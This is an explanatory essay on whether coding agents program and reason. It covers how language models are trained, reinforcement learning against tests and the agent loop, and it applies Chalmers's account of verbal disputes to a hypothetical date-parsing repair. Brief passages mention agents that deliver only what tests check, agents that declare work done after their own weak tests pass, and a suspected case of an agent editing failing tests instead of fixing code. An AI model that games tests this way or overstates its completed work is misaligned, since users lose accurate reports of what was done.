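# Whether AI That Writes Code Is Programming and Reasoning, and How Definitions Change Claims About Its Abilities

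## How AI models produce code, and what makes a dispute verbal

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop in which it can read and edit files, run software and see the results. Companies now use these agents to write much of their new software, and people disagree about what to call this activity. Some call it programming and say that the models reason their way to a solution. Others think that programming involves more than producing code that works, or that a system that generates text one fragment at a time does nothing that should be called reasoning. This disagreement is partly about what the systems can do and partly just about what "programming" and "reasoning" mean. The two parts are easy to confuse because people express both in the same sentences, such as "AI can program" and "no, it can't". Separating them requires some knowledge of how the systems work and of what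 philosophers call a verbal dispute.

### Predicting text, including code

A language model works on tokens, which OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin describes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) as integers that index into the model's vocabulary. A token may stand for a short word, a piece of a longer one, or a bracket. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. For example, if a function that adds a and b breaks off after "return a +", nearly all the probability should fall on "b". Producing a function 200 tokens long takes 200 runs of the model.

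Training sets the probabilities. The usual objective is to predict each token from the tokens before it, according to *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, a survey of more than 300 papers (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026). The model gives a text x₁ … xₙ the probability p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁), and training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, to raise this product for the texts in the training collection. Nobody has to write down the grammar of Python, because a model that gives a closing bracket a high probability where one belongs predicts Python files better than a model that doesn't, and training adjusts the parameters in that direction.

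The collections are very large, and developers choose how much code to include. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent model trained on about 10.6 trillion tokens, divided broadly into web text and general knowledge, source code, and mathematics. The code includes openly licensed files from public repositories, which store software projects' files and their history. It also includes web pages that contain code, and artificial data that pairs code with summaries, tests or translations into other programming languages. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes another model, trained on about 8.2 trillion tokens, whose developers substantially increased the share of whole-repository code and of records of tool use. These records contain a command, its output and the next command, like the sessions an agent will later produce.

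After this stage, a model continues text plausibly, but the code it writes can still be wrong. For example, a date function may look like thousands of others and still mishandle leap years. Developers therefore add a training stage based on whether the model's code works.

### Reinforcement learning against tests

Software developers have long checked their work with tests, short pieces of code that run part of a program on a known input and compare the output with the expected one. In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, a procedure scores them, and training makes high-scoring sequences of tokens more likely. For code, tests can provide the scores. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a minimal scoring program, about two dozen lines long. The program writes the model's code and the tests into a temporary folder, runs the tests, and returns 1 if they all pass,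 or 0 if any test fails or the run takes longer than three seconds.

Reinforcement learning is a large part of why coding improved so quickly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, credits it with gains in coding and mathematics, two fields where software can check solutions automatically. This training is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm.

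*CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Xiaomi and three universities built such training tasks in bulk from working open-source software. An agent picked out one piece of functionality, removed the code behind it, and wrote a specification of the missing part's inputs, its observable behavior, and the names other code uses to call it. An agent also wrote tests by running the original code and recording its output. The team then checked each task in six fresh environments. The code with the functionality removed had to fail the tests in two of them, and the original code had to pass in the other four. This left 5,545 tasks from 3,185 codebases in 23 programming languages. The model in training never had access to the tests, which the system added only to grade a finished attempt.

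The team trained Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 model with 32 attempts at each task, giving each attempt a reward of 1 for passing or 0 for failing. The training method, group relative policy optimization, compares each attempt with the others at the same task. Suppose 8 of the 32 pass. The average reward is 0.25, so a passing attempt is 0.75 above the average and a failing one is 0.25 below it. After some rescaling, the training makes the token choices in the 8 passing attempts more likely and those in the 24 failing attempts less likely. If all 32 pass or all 32 fail, every attempt equals the average and the model learns nothing from the comparison. Ye and colleagues kept only tasks that a separate screening model sometimes passed and sometimes failed, but they give a different reason. They say that when every attempt has the same outcome, the tests may be too weak or the task statement may lack a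 requirement.

The gains carried over to DeepSWE, a set of software tasks that other researchers built, where the model's pass rate rose from 10.0% to 21.7%. As training went on, the agent also explored the codebase more and ran a wider variety of checks on its own work, although the reward depended only on the hidden tests.

It therefore matters what the tests cover, since coding agents "deliver what you check, not what you requested", as the subtitle of *Building to the Test* (2026) puts it. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) describes the two standard kinds of test. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and must pass on the new, which shows that the repair works. Pass-to-pass tests must pass on both, which shows that the repair has not broken something else. Ye and colleagues deliberately designed both kinds not to test points that the task leaves open. If a task statement requires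 a certain type of error but doesn't specify the wording of the error message, their tests check only the type. This is fair to the model, since several different solutions may be correct. But the model also gets the same reward however it settles an open point, even if it gives no sign that the point was open.

### Intermediate tokens

Many current models write a lot of text before they give an answer. If the task is to fix a broken function, this text might contain a restatement of the request, a possible cause, a few lines following up on that cause, and then a switch to another. People often call this text a "chain of thought" or "reasoning trace". Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue against those names and use "intermediate tokens" instead, which leaves open what the text is.

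The model predicts each intermediate token from the tokens before it, then predicts the answer from all of them, so a result written down early is available later. Users first got this effect by telling the model to think step by step. Anand and colleagues recount that this instruction often improved results in arithmetic, logical deduction and similar tasks. Developers now train for the effect directly. As Kambhampati and colleagues describe DeepSeek's R1, the model receives a problem, generates intermediate tokens and ends with an answer between special markers. An outside checker examines the answer, and training then makes sequences that end in correct answers more likely and those that end in wrong answers less likely.

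The checker ignores the intermediate tokens, so an attempt that includes a false step or irrelevant text there still earns the full reward if its answer is correct. Kambhampati and colleagues regard it as beyond dispute that intermediate tokens improve performance. They object to inferring from this improvement, and from the text's resemblance to human writing, that the text records how the model reached its answer. Anand and colleagues, who use the word "reasoning" throughout their survey, also doubt that the text faithfully reflects the underlying computation.

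Users often don't see this text. OpenAI's o1 model hid its intermediate tokens and sometimes showed a tidied summary. Bolin's example from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a short readable summary next to an encrypted block, and both go back to the model with the next query.

### The loop of editing, running and correcting

A model on its own only produces text. To make a coding agent, developers surround it with ordinary software, which they call a harness, that carries out certain of the model's outputs as commands. Bolin describes the cycle in Codex:

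1. The harness assembles a prompt. It contains instructions, a list of the tools the model may call, a description of the folder it is working in, and the user's request.
2. The model generates tokens. These amount either to a message for the user or to a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder.
3. If there is a tool call, the harness runs it and adds the output to the end of the prompt.
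4. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message and no further tool call.

Every query therefore repeats the whole history of the job, with the latest output at the end. At the thirtieth step, the model can still use only what it learned in training and what is in the prompt. When the prompt nears its maximum length, the harness replaces the history with a summary, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for a rival agent, warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost.

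In the same documentation's example, an agent asked to "fix the failing tests" might run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. The error message enters the prompt as text, and the model takes it into account when predicting the next edit, so correction needs no separate mechanism. Claude Code also has a tool that lets the agent stop and ask the user questions when a request is unclear.

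A model can decide that a job is finished without outside confirmation. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes a loop that stops when Claude judges that it has completed the task or needs more context, and the person then takes over the checking. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested agents with no person checking their work. The agents declared a request done once their own tests passed, even when those tests had missed a mistake.

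These agents now do a great deal of real work. In November 2026, Cuadron and Gupta reported that ten current agents completed nearly all requests on real open-source projects when given one at a time, but only about half of the chains of 20 requests in which each request built on the last. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast progress in the abilities needed for AI research. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for each day of human work. In *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, Kerner (2026) covers a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a vendor of AI code review, in which 47% said that their organizations rely on agents to review the code those agents wrote.

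### An illustration: the date job

In a hypothetical example, a function in a company's software that reads dates from forms has started to fail, and an employee asks a coding agent to repair it. The agent reads the file that contains the function, the files that use it, and the tests. It edits the function and runs the tests. Two fail, one on a two-digit year and one on a stray space. The error messages are added to the prompt, the agent edits the function again, and every test passes. The agent reports that the function works.

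An American would read 03/04/2026 as March 4, and most Europeans would read it as April 3. The employee hadn't said in the request which reading to use, no file contained a date convention, and no test included an ambiguous date. The agent chose the month-first reading without asking.

If the people who fill in the forms write the day first, any date with a day of 12 or lower can also be read as month-first. There are 144 such dates in a year. Twelve of them, such as 05/05, are the same either way. Reading the month first puts the other 132 into the company's records as the wrong date, without an error message.

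### Verbal disputes

Two people who disagree about whether the agent programmed in the date job may disagree about what happened, or they may just use the word "program" differently. The classic example of the second situation comes from a 1907 lecture by the American philosopher William James, *What Pragmatism Means*, which Standard Ebooks reprints. James came back from a walk to find a camping party arguing fiercely about a man and a squirrel. The squirrel clings to a tree trunk, and the man stands on the opposite side. He moves quickly round the tree to get a look at the squirrel, but the squirrel moves just as fast and keeps the trunk between them. The man certainly goes round the tree, but the campers disagreed about whether he goes round the squirrel.

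The party had split evenly, and each side wanted James's vote. James answered that it depends on what "going round" means. If it means passing from the north of the squirrel to the east, then to the south, then to the west and back to the north, the man goes round it. If it means being first in front of the squirrel, then on its right, then behind it, then on its left, he doesn't, because the squirrel always keeps its belly toward him. Most of the party were satisfied. One or two called the answer a "shuffling evasion" and insisted that they meant plain English "round".

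In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers turns the example into a definition. A dispute over a sentence is verbal when the two parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in the sentence, and the dispute "arises wholly in virtue of this disagreement". "In virtue of" here means that the disagreement about meaning has to explain the dispute over the sentence. Chalmers rules out, for instance, a case where a quarrel about a word makes two people enemies and their enmity then leads them to disagree about something else.

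A dispute can meet this definition even if neither party can say exactly what they mean. Chalmers's example is from *Moby-Dick*, whose narrator, Ishmael, insists against the naturalist Linnaeus that a whale is a fish. The two could agree that whales look like fish on the outside and have lungs and warm blood, yet still disagree about whether they are fish, without either having a precise definition of "fish". The definition also applies to the case of James's unsatisfied campers. Suppose "round" has one correct meaning in plain English, and everyone in the party intends to use it. Then one side is wrong, but the dispute is still verbal because the mistake is about a word. Both sides know where the man and the squirrel were at every moment.

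Chalmers's slides *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress* give a rough test for whether a dispute is verbal, which is whether the parties would agree about the sentence if they agreed about the word. For example, people who agree on what "planet" means will agree on whether Pluto is one. The dispute over whether Oswald killed Kennedy is substantive, because it may remain even after the parties agree on what "killed" means. Some disputes are mixed, with a difference over meaning explaining part of the disagreement and a difference over the facts explaining the rest. Chalmers's procedure for separating the two starts by banning the disputed word.

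Whether a dispute over a sentence is verbal therefore depends on what the parties already agree on, not on the sentence alone. Chalmers illustrates this with the sentence "the man goes around the squirrel". If two people agree on how the man and the animals moved, they can only be disagreeing about the word "around", so their dispute is verbal. If they instead agree that the man went around some animal but disagree about whether it was a squirrel or a mouse, their dispute over the same sentence is substantive.

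The date job could give rise to either a verbal or a substantive dispute. Suppose a manager says, "The agent did the programming on this repair", and an auditor disagrees. Both accept that rewriting the function so that it passed the tests would count as programming, but the auditor suspects that the agent left the function unchanged and altered the two failing tests. Their dispute is substantive because it is about what the agent did, and they can settle it by checking the repository's history.

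Now suppose that an engineer denies the manager's sentence too, and that both have read the complete record of the session. They agree that the agent changed the function and left the tests alone, that two tests failed and then passed, and that nobody had specified how to read 03/04/2026, so the agent took the month first without asking. They agree on how the model produced each edit. They also expect the agent to behave the same way next time, and would both advise the employee to find out whether the customers write the day or the month first. The manager uses "programming" in a narrow sense, for turning a settled specification into instructions a computer can run, and thinks that the agent did this for everything the request and the tests had settled. The engineer uses the word in a broad sense that also includes working out what the software should do and keeping an understanding of it,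 and denies the sentence because the agent guessed on the one point where this job required that.

In the slides, Chalmers considers two people who disagree about whether an object is a car but agree on every statement about it that doesn't contain the word "car". He concludes that their disagreement must be verbal. He makes exceptions for a few very basic concepts, such as consciousness, but "programming" is probably not one of them. The manager and the engineer are in the same position, because they could reread the whole record of the session without finding anything that either had missed.

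## The view that AI programs because it produces working software

In the date job, the manager said the agent had programmed because it turned a request into code that ran and passed the tests. This is an outcome definition of programming, meaning one based only on the result. People who define programming this way can cite the earliest uses of the word and a long history of machines taking over work that only programmers had done.

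### Early definitions

*What Is Programming?*, in Communications of the ACM, summarizes a 2002 account of how definitions of programming had changed, by Alan Blackwell, a computer scientist at Cambridge. At first, programming meant drawing up a schedule of the individual operations a calculation required. Later it meant translating from a language convenient for people into one convenient for the computer. Blackwell's *First Steps in Programming* also quotes a 1959 textbook that defines the program as the sequence of basic operations and programming as "the process of preparing it".

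A coding agent does all of this. The agent in the date job turned an English request into a sequence of operations that a computer could run. None of these definitions requires that a human prepare the sequence, or that whoever prepares it know what the calculation is for. The essay in Communications of the ACM favors a broader meaning that includes creativity and an understanding of the problem. But it accepts that if the profession adopts the narrow definitions, AI may well make all programming redundant.

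They also surveyed people who teach compulsory introductory programming courses in Danish higher education. Of the 146 they contacted, 81 replied, most of them course assistants. About 35% defined programming in terms of writing code or instructions, and 36% in terms of solving problems. When asked what makes a good programmer, respondents barely mentioned writing instructions. The most common answers, at 20% each, were problem-solving, the ability to abstract and break problems down, and writing readable code. A teacher could therefore think, without contradiction, that an AI programs but isn't a good programmer.

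In computing, "programming" first referred to something the machine did. A history column in Communications of the ACM traces the word's first use for computers to the time of ENIAC, an American machine of the 1940s, when it described how the machine's own wires, circuits and switches set off the right sequence of operations. In *Keynote Address*, the computing pioneer Grace Hopper (1978) recalled that the people who wrote programs for another early computer, the Harvard Mark I, were called "coders" because the word "programmer" hadn't yet come over from England.

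### Automatic programming

Hopper (1952), in *The Education of a Computer*, proposed handing the programming to the machine. Suppose a mathematician wants to compute y = e^(−x²) · sin(cx) for many values of x. In Hopper's scheme for the UNIVAC, an early commercial computer, the mathematician first splits the formula into steps:

- u = x²
- U = e^(−u)
- v = cx
- V = sin v
- y = U · V

For each step, the mathematician looks up the code for a subroutine, a short, tested set of instructions, in a catalogue and lists its inputs and outputs. A "compiling routine" then directs the UNIVAC to find the subroutines, fit them together and write out a complete program. Hopper wrote that with a well-stocked library, programming took hours instead of weeks, and that because the UNIVAC did the programming, the programmer could go back to being a mathematician.

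In the 1950s, people used the term "automatic programming" for assemblers, which turn short names for instructions into machine code, and for compilers, which translate programs from languages such as Fortran. Rich and Waters (1992), in *Approaches to Automatic Programming*, point out that the term was quite appropriate then. By 1992, nobody would have used it for either, though compilers were no less capable. Few people still wrote machine code by hand, and "programming" had come to mean the work that was left, such as writing in Fortran and its successors.

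The meaning of "compiler" also changed, according to *Programming in America in the 1950s* (Backus, 1976). John Backus led the team that created Fortran at IBM. Speakers at a 1954 symposium used "compiler" for several systems, two of which were essentially primitive assemblers. Nobody there used it for the system Halcombe Laning and Neal Zierler had built at MIT, which could translate algebraic formulas. Backus considers that system the first algebraic compiler. Anyone who judged these systems by their names would have ranked their abilities in the wrong order.

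### The objection that it isn't real programming

Many programmers of the time denied that a machine could write programs. Hopper's example is the Sort-Merge Generator, written by her colleague Betty Holberton. Given a description of some files, it produced a program that sorted and merged them and managed reading and writing the tapes. Hopper recalled that the "Establishment" still told her that a computer could not write a program because it lacked a human being's imagination and dexterity. She replied that Holberton's generator contained the human dexterity, and that a computer could do such jobs "so long as they were completely defined".

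Backus met the same attitude among the programmers of the 1950s. He describes them as a priesthood who thought it foolish and arrogant to imagine that a mechanical process could perform the feats of invention needed to write an efficient program. The Fortran compiler then produced programs that were as efficient as hand-written ones, and often more so. This part of the dispute was substantive because the skeptics had made a prediction about efficiency that people could test by timing the programs.

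Steven Sinofsky, who once ran Microsoft's Windows division, applies this history to AI. He tells people who think that coding with AI will make humans dumber or "isn't real programming" that critics have used this argument against every generation of programming tools since Fortran (quoted on developer Simon Willison's blog, 2024).

Tim O'Reilly, the founder of the publisher O'Reilly Media, gives a longer version. The first programmers connected circuits by hand. Later programmers entered binary code by flipping switches, then wrote in assembly language, and then in Fortran and COBOL. Operating systems freed most programmers from writing the code that controls disks and printers, and web tools let people who couldn't program build their own sites. Each change made old skills less important, but there were more programmers than ever. O'Reilly therefore expects AI to end only the current form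 of programming.

This history is a good reason to distrust confident statements that a new tool can't do real programming. It is weaker evidence that AI does program, for two reasons. One is that the list leaves out the failures. Backus also remembered systems whose promoters suggested that they had almost human abilities to understand what users needed. These systems turned out to do tedious clerical work and have many exceptions to their rules, so the critics who dismissed them were right.

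Sinofsky and O'Reilly are mostly defending the people who use the tools. When a scientist writes something in Fortran and compiles it, people say that the scientist programmed, not the compiler. If a coding agent is like a compiler, then the programmer is the person who writes the prompt. The historical argument can therefore support the claim that AI programs, if "programming" means what it meant in 1952, or the claim that people program when they use AI, if the word has its later meaning.

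### How an agent differs from a compiler

A compiler starts from a program whose meaning is already fixed. It is correct if the compiled program gives the same output as the original for every input on which the language defines what the original does. The compiler still has choices to make. The Fortran compiler, for instance, had to decide how to use the machine's index registers, a small set of fast storage locations. Such choices affect the program's speed but shouldn't affect its answers.

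A request in English usually fits many programs that give different answers. Rich and Waters illustrate this with a function that reads a string of characters. If the string contains an octal number (one written with only the digits 0 to 7), the function returns the number's value, and otherwise it returns −1. For the string "17", the value is 8 × 1 + 7 = 15. This description leaves open whether the number may have a minus sign. If it may, the string "-1" produces −1, which is also the signal for an invalid string. The description also leaves open what should happen when a number is too large for the computer to represent. Their version, written in the language Pascal, rules out signs and lets oversized numbers overflow. A programmer or an agent given only the English has to make both decisions, while a compiler given the Pascal code has to preserve them.

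More careful writing reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Rich and Waters argue that requirements can never be complete. For a cash machine, it is easy to state that the customer inserts a card, enters a password and selects an amount, but a complete description would also have to cover the layout of every screen, the response time, protection against fraud inside the bank, and the right reaction to every possible error. They conclude that an automatic programming system must make reasonable assumptions about whatever the user left out, and explain them so that the user can correct them. In 1992 they thought conversation in ordinary English was far beyond the AI of the day. Such conversation is now routine, but their argument still holds, because the missing information isn't in the request, however well a system understands English.

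Sarkar and Drosos (2025), in *Vibe coding*, describe a user building an exchange-rate application with a model. The user asked for historical exchange rates without saying that they wanted a range of dates, and the model built a date picker for a single day. The user found this good enough and carried on. Later the user explicitly asked for a range in another part of the application, but the new code still fetched rates for only one day. The user blamed the earlier choice, which by then was part of the code the model was working from.

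Hopper's condition that the job be completely defined holds for a compiler but often not for an agent. In the date job, neither the request nor the tests settled how to read 03/04/2026. If the employee had specified the date order, the agent's job would have been much closer to a compiler's, at least on that point.

This difference weakens the comparison with compilers, but I don't need it to weaken the claim that AI programs.

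Human programmers often get incomplete requests, and filling in the gaps is part of their job. An AI agent that fills them in does more of that job than any compiler does. Whether it does this well enough is a separate question, as is whether programming also requires the lasting understanding of a program that the computer scientist Peter Naur described.

### Whether people who prompt are programming

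If the agent is the programmer, it isn't obvious what to call the person who instructs it. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" in a February 2025 post that Sarkar and Drosos quote at length. Karpathy described accepting every change without reading it and pasting error messages back to the model without comment. In the same post, he called this both "a new kind of coding" and "not really coding". The two statements are compatible if "coding" means producing software in the first and working with the code oneself in the second.

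Other people who work this way call it programming. In interviews and online comments collected for *Good Vibrations?* (2025), they described vibe coding as a new programming paradigm based on conversation. Vibe coders ask the AI in situations where programmers would traditionally have read or changed the program themselves. One commenter treated ChatGPT as the builder, defining vibe coding as "when you ask ChatGPT to build software for you".

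Rich and Waters give a reason to count at least some prompting as programming. They think programming is typified by the tasks involved rather than by what the finished text looks like. Maintaining a complicated spreadsheet over several years is very similar to maintaining a program, even though spreadsheets were supposed to let people work without programming. The same can be true of prompts. One developer whom Sarkar and Drosos observed kept a file of standing instructions for the model, listing her languages and libraries, and revised it when the model didn't follow it. She was designing, debugging and maintaining a text that controlled what a computer did.

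Blackwell's account is broader still. Someone who programs specifies what should happen later, in situations they can't yet see, whereas someone who deletes a word in a document sees the effect at once. On this account, setting a video recorder has something in common with writing software. Blackwell recommends that when people say they are programming, researchers study what they do rather than question whether it is really programming. This is sensible advice for studying users, but it can't settle a disagreement between two people who describe the same activity differently.

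Matt Welsh, director of AI systems at Palantir, takes the opposite position in Communications of the ACM's *Catching the Vibe of Vibe Coding*. When you ask someone to pick up some grapefruit at the store, you leave the decisions to them instead of giving step-by-step instructions. Welsh expects people to instruct AI the same way, and thinks this won't look at all like programming. The division of work in ordinary software projects offers some support for his view. In Rich and Waters's example of a company that needs an accounting system, a manager writes a brief, vague requirement, an accounting expert makes it detailed, an analyst turns it into a specification, and a programmer writes the code. Nobody calls the manager a programmer, and a person who types one vague sentence to an agent contributes about as much as the manager.

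How much the person contributes varies a lot. Sarkar and Drosos analyzed about eight and a half hours of video in which four programmers vibe coded and explained what they were doing. Most of them did far more than Karpathy's description suggests. One noticed that his application was set to connect to the wrong database and fixed the configuration by hand. Another, who worked on a codebase of 150,000 lines, reviewed the model's changes to keep out overcomplicated code, and a viewer objected that "code review is not vibe coding". Sarkar and Drosos conclude that expertise had moved from writing code to guiding and checking it. All four were experienced programmers performing for an audience with the tools of early 2025, so the study can't show how much a beginner contributes, or how much correction today's agents need. Cuadron and Gupta's results on chains of requests suggest that longer projects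 need more correction.

The meaning of "programming" may change again. In an email to O'Reilly, Chip Huyen, who wrote a book on AI engineering, compared the word to "writing." When few people could read, "writing" meant physically putting words on paper, and people regarded it as intellectual work. Now it means arranging ideas into readable text. Huyen expects "programming" to come to mean arranging ideas into programs that a computer can run, once machines can do the physical work of coding. If that happens, the sentence "AI programs" could become less accurate without any change in what AI does.

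### Who programmed in the date job

The answer for the date job changes with the definition, although the events stay the same:

| Definition of programming | The agent | The employee |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing a sequence of operations for a computer | Programmed | Didn't program |
| The way that humans get computers to do their bidding (O'Reilly) | Didn't program, as it isn't human | Programmed |
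| Deciding on requirements, specifying, designing, coding and debugging (Blackwell) | Did the design, coding and debugging, and settled the date order by default | Set the basic requirement |
| Producing software that passes the available tests | Programmed | Did so only through the agent |

The manager uses the last definition, and its result depends on which tests were available. If the customers write the day before the month, the function passes every test but records 132 dates a year incorrectly. Under a stricter outcome definition, which requires the software to work for its users, the repair would be a failure.

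That failure doesn't refute the view that the agent programmed. A human contractor given the same request could have made the same assumption and delivered the same function. The company would have complained that the contractor had programmed badly or should have asked about the date order, but it would hardly have denied that the contractor had programmed. Someone who says that the contractor programmed but the agent didn't needs a reason other than the code, because the code is identical.

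## The view that programming means working out what a program should do

If a human contractor delivers the same date function as the agent, anyone who says that only the contractor programmed has to base that claim on something other than the code. It could be the work of deciding in detail what the software should do, which Natalie Weizenbaum, in *So-Called "AI" Cannot Program*, considers the essential part of programming. Or it could be the understanding that programmers keep after finishing the code and rely on to change it. Peter Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that this understanding, rather than the code, is the main thing programmers produce. Weizenbaum and Naur both use "programming" in the broad sense.

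### Refining a loose idea

Weizenbaum distinguishes a structure's syntax, which is how its parts fit together, from its semantics, which is the meaning that people give it. A computer holds ones and zeros and changes them according to complicated rules, but it takes people to interpret some of them as a map to the nearest ramen restaurant. She first defines programming as making a computer carry out a task that has this kind of meaning.

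She doesn't rely on the argument that models can't program because they aren't sentient and so can't supply meaning. She considers that the easy way out. When a person asks a model for a virtual pet, the person can still supply the meaning, even if nothing in the model understands the request. She therefore needs a further argument, which is about what programmers spend their time on.

Most of that time goes into thinking. Some of it is what she calls scut work, such as getting a program to start, figuring out a badly designed library, or producing repetitive code. She admits that models can help with this, though she doesn't think the help is worth the drawbacks. A participant in *Conversation*, a discussion on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, similarly concedes that a model can produce a working template for a web service in seconds, but says real software work is more than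 getting code to compile.

The rest of the thinking is about what the program should do. Programmers start with a loose goal and eventually get stuck because the program behaves unexpectedly, the compiler rejects it, or they can't decide what to call one of its parts. Weizenbaum traces all of these problems to gaps in the original idea. A computer needs far more precision than people use in ordinary thinking, so writing the code exposes gaps that the programmer didn't know about and now has to close. She defines programming as "the iterative refinement of a semantic task" until a machine can execute it.

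Her grandfather, the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, made the same argument in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Natalie Weizenbaum read it only after writing her essay, and quotes it in a later post. He compared programming to ordinary writing, in which an author writes "because" and then discovers that he doesn't know the reason. Eloquence can hide this gap from a reader, but a computer is "a merciless critic". He concluded that people often program to understand something, rather than because they already understand it. Her essay is undated, but she says his book came out nearly fifty years earlier, so she probably wrote it in 2024 or 2025.

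Finally, Weizenbaum argues that models can't refine a task because they make no choices. In her view, a model always produces the most likely structure for its input. At best, the resulting program's meaning will be the average of all the similar programs in the training data. More probably, the model will divide the program into parts that look suitable but don't quite fit the task. And if the average did fit, she adds, people could have used one of the existing programs.

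### Definitions and predictions in the argument

Some of these premises are definitions. No experiment can refute the claim that refinement is the heart of programming and scut work isn't, and a person who thinks both are programming disagrees with Weizenbaum about what the word means. The premise that meaning comes from people is also mostly a definition. Her claims about what models will produce are predictions, and the evidence on them by late 2026 is mixed.

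The amount of code that agents write does little to test her view, because she grants for the sake of argument that models may one day write large programs that run. Willison (2025) quotes Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, on thirty days in which the agent wrote every line. Cherny completed 259 pull requests (sets of changes submitted to a project), which added 40,000 lines and removed 38,000. These figures don't show who decided what each change was for. The removals are some evidence against her description of models as a fancy form of copy and paste, since a tool that only pasted would mostly add lines.

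Her most important prediction is that output will resemble the average of similar programs. Bertrand Meyer made a similar complaint in *AI Does Not Help Programmers* (2023), after trying ChatGPT and finding almost no use for it in his own programming. He explained that AI produces programs "inferred from many earlier programs it has seen", which look correct but come with no guarantee (quoted in Hackaday, 2023). His practical verdict is out of date, because companies now use agents for much of their new software. He is still right that the code comes without a guarantee, though this is also true of most code that people write.

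Models don't generally produce an average of the code they were trained on. Suppose that 70 of every 100 date functions in a training collection read the month first and the rest read the day first. A model that has only learned to predict text, and has no other information, should read the month first about 70% of the time, but each function it writes will use one order or the other. If the prompt mentions that the customers are Danish, the day-first reading becomes more likely. Reinforcement learning moves the model further from what is common, because it rewards whatever passes the tests. In the training that Ye and colleagues describe, the tests came from the behavior of one particular codebase, so a typical solution that behaved differently received no reward. AI systems have also proved mathematical results that nobody had proved before, which an average of earlier proofs would not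 contain.

A weaker version of the prediction holds up better. Where the request, the files and the tests all leave a point open, nothing pushes the model away from the most common choice. This fits the impression Sean Goedecke, an engineer, gives in *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*. He writes that agents do a good job on ordinary applications of kinds common in training data, and that he can believe they might struggle with something "truly weird".

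Weizenbaum also predicts that the copies will pile up until nobody can maintain them. Cuadron and Gupta found that agents completed nearly all single requests but only about half of the chains of 20. This finding may not confirm her prediction. If an agent gets each request right with probability p, whatever the state of the code, it completes a chain of 20 with probability p²⁰. Since 0.966²⁰ is about 0.5, an agent that fails 3.4% of requests would complete about half of its chains even if it never made the code harder to work on. The finding would confirm her prediction only if the failure rate rose along the chain.

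Finally, Natalie Weizenbaum (2025) expects models to hold back the invention of better tools. Programmers invent tools to avoid tedious work, and she thinks that people who hand this work to a model will stop inventing them. In a good example from her own career, she recalls becoming the main developer of Haml, which spares web developers from typing HTML's closing tags, and then working on Sass, which began as the same idea for style sheets. Her prediction is plausible but very hard to check, since it is about tools that nobody has built.

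Her premise that models "cannot choose" could be a definition or a prediction. If choosing requires a mind, the premise is a definition, and it returns to the easy argument she declined to make. If choosing means responding to the particulars of a task, the premise is a prediction, and coding agents are evidence against it. An agent encounters unexpected behavior and compiler errors, two of her three examples of a wall, when it runs its code, and it then revises the code until the problem goes away. The agent in the date job did this with the two-digit year and the stray space.

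Another objection is to her premise that a program needs so much rigor. In *On Natural Language Programming* (2025), Don Syme, a researcher at GitHub Next, says he thinks well-written English is now enough to guide computers through useful tasks repeatedly. In a second essay, *What Kind of Programming is Natural Language Programming?* (2025), he adds that apparent ambiguity is often useful generality, and that the art is often in specifying less. This is true of the stray space, because someone who doesn't mention it probably doesn't care how the function handles it, as long as the date comes out right. But the argument fails for 03/04/2026, which has one right reading and one wrong one. The employee left both points out of the request, and nothing in its wording shows which one mattered.

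Many people who work with agents still do this part of the job themselves, as her concession about the person directing the model suggests. *Agentic Programming* (2026), on Fowler's site, describes developers who prompt a model, review its code, and remain responsible for what the software does. In Willison's summary of how agents work, a skilled person who understands both the subject and the agent starts by setting it a clear task. Bolici, Crowston and colleagues, in *Rethinking Programming Skills in the Age of Generative AI*, call the earliest part of this work "framing", which means working out the goal, the constraints and the parts of a problem before writing any prompt. They also point out that the ability to judge code seems to depend on having learned to write it, which the tools let beginners skip. This is close to Joseph Weizenbaum's point that programming something teaches people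 what they mean by it. People who leave the programming to an agent can lose that benefit even when its code is excellent.

### Naur on what programmers know

Naur gave his paper as a talk in Copenhagen in 1984. He took programming to be the whole activity of matching some part of the world to what a computer can do, including changing the program as that part of the world changes. In his main example, group A wrote a compiler for a programming language L. Group B wanted a compiler for L with modest extensions, on a different computer, and decided to start from group A's. Group A gave them the full annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice.

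Group B designed the extensions and sent its proposals to group A for review. In several major cases, group B did not use facilities that were built into the compiler's structure and discussed at length in the documentation. It instead proposed patches that would have destroyed the structure's power and simplicity. Group A saw this instantly each time and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's guidance. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but the many additions around it had made it ineffective.

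Group B were highly motivated and had everything in writing, so Naur concluded that group A knew something that the writing didn't convey. He called this knowledge a theory, in the sense used by the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A person with a theory of some activity can carry it out and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. For instance, someone who has Newton's theory of mechanics knows that force equals mass times acceleration, and can also see how this law applies to pendulums and planets and recognize other situations where it applies.

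In Naur's view, a programmer who has the theory of a program can do three things that the documents can't do for them:

- They can explain which part of the world each part of the program corresponds to, and why the rest of the world is irrelevant to it.
- They can justify why each part is the way it is. The justification may cite design rules, but the decision that a rule applies here rests on the programmer's own judgment.
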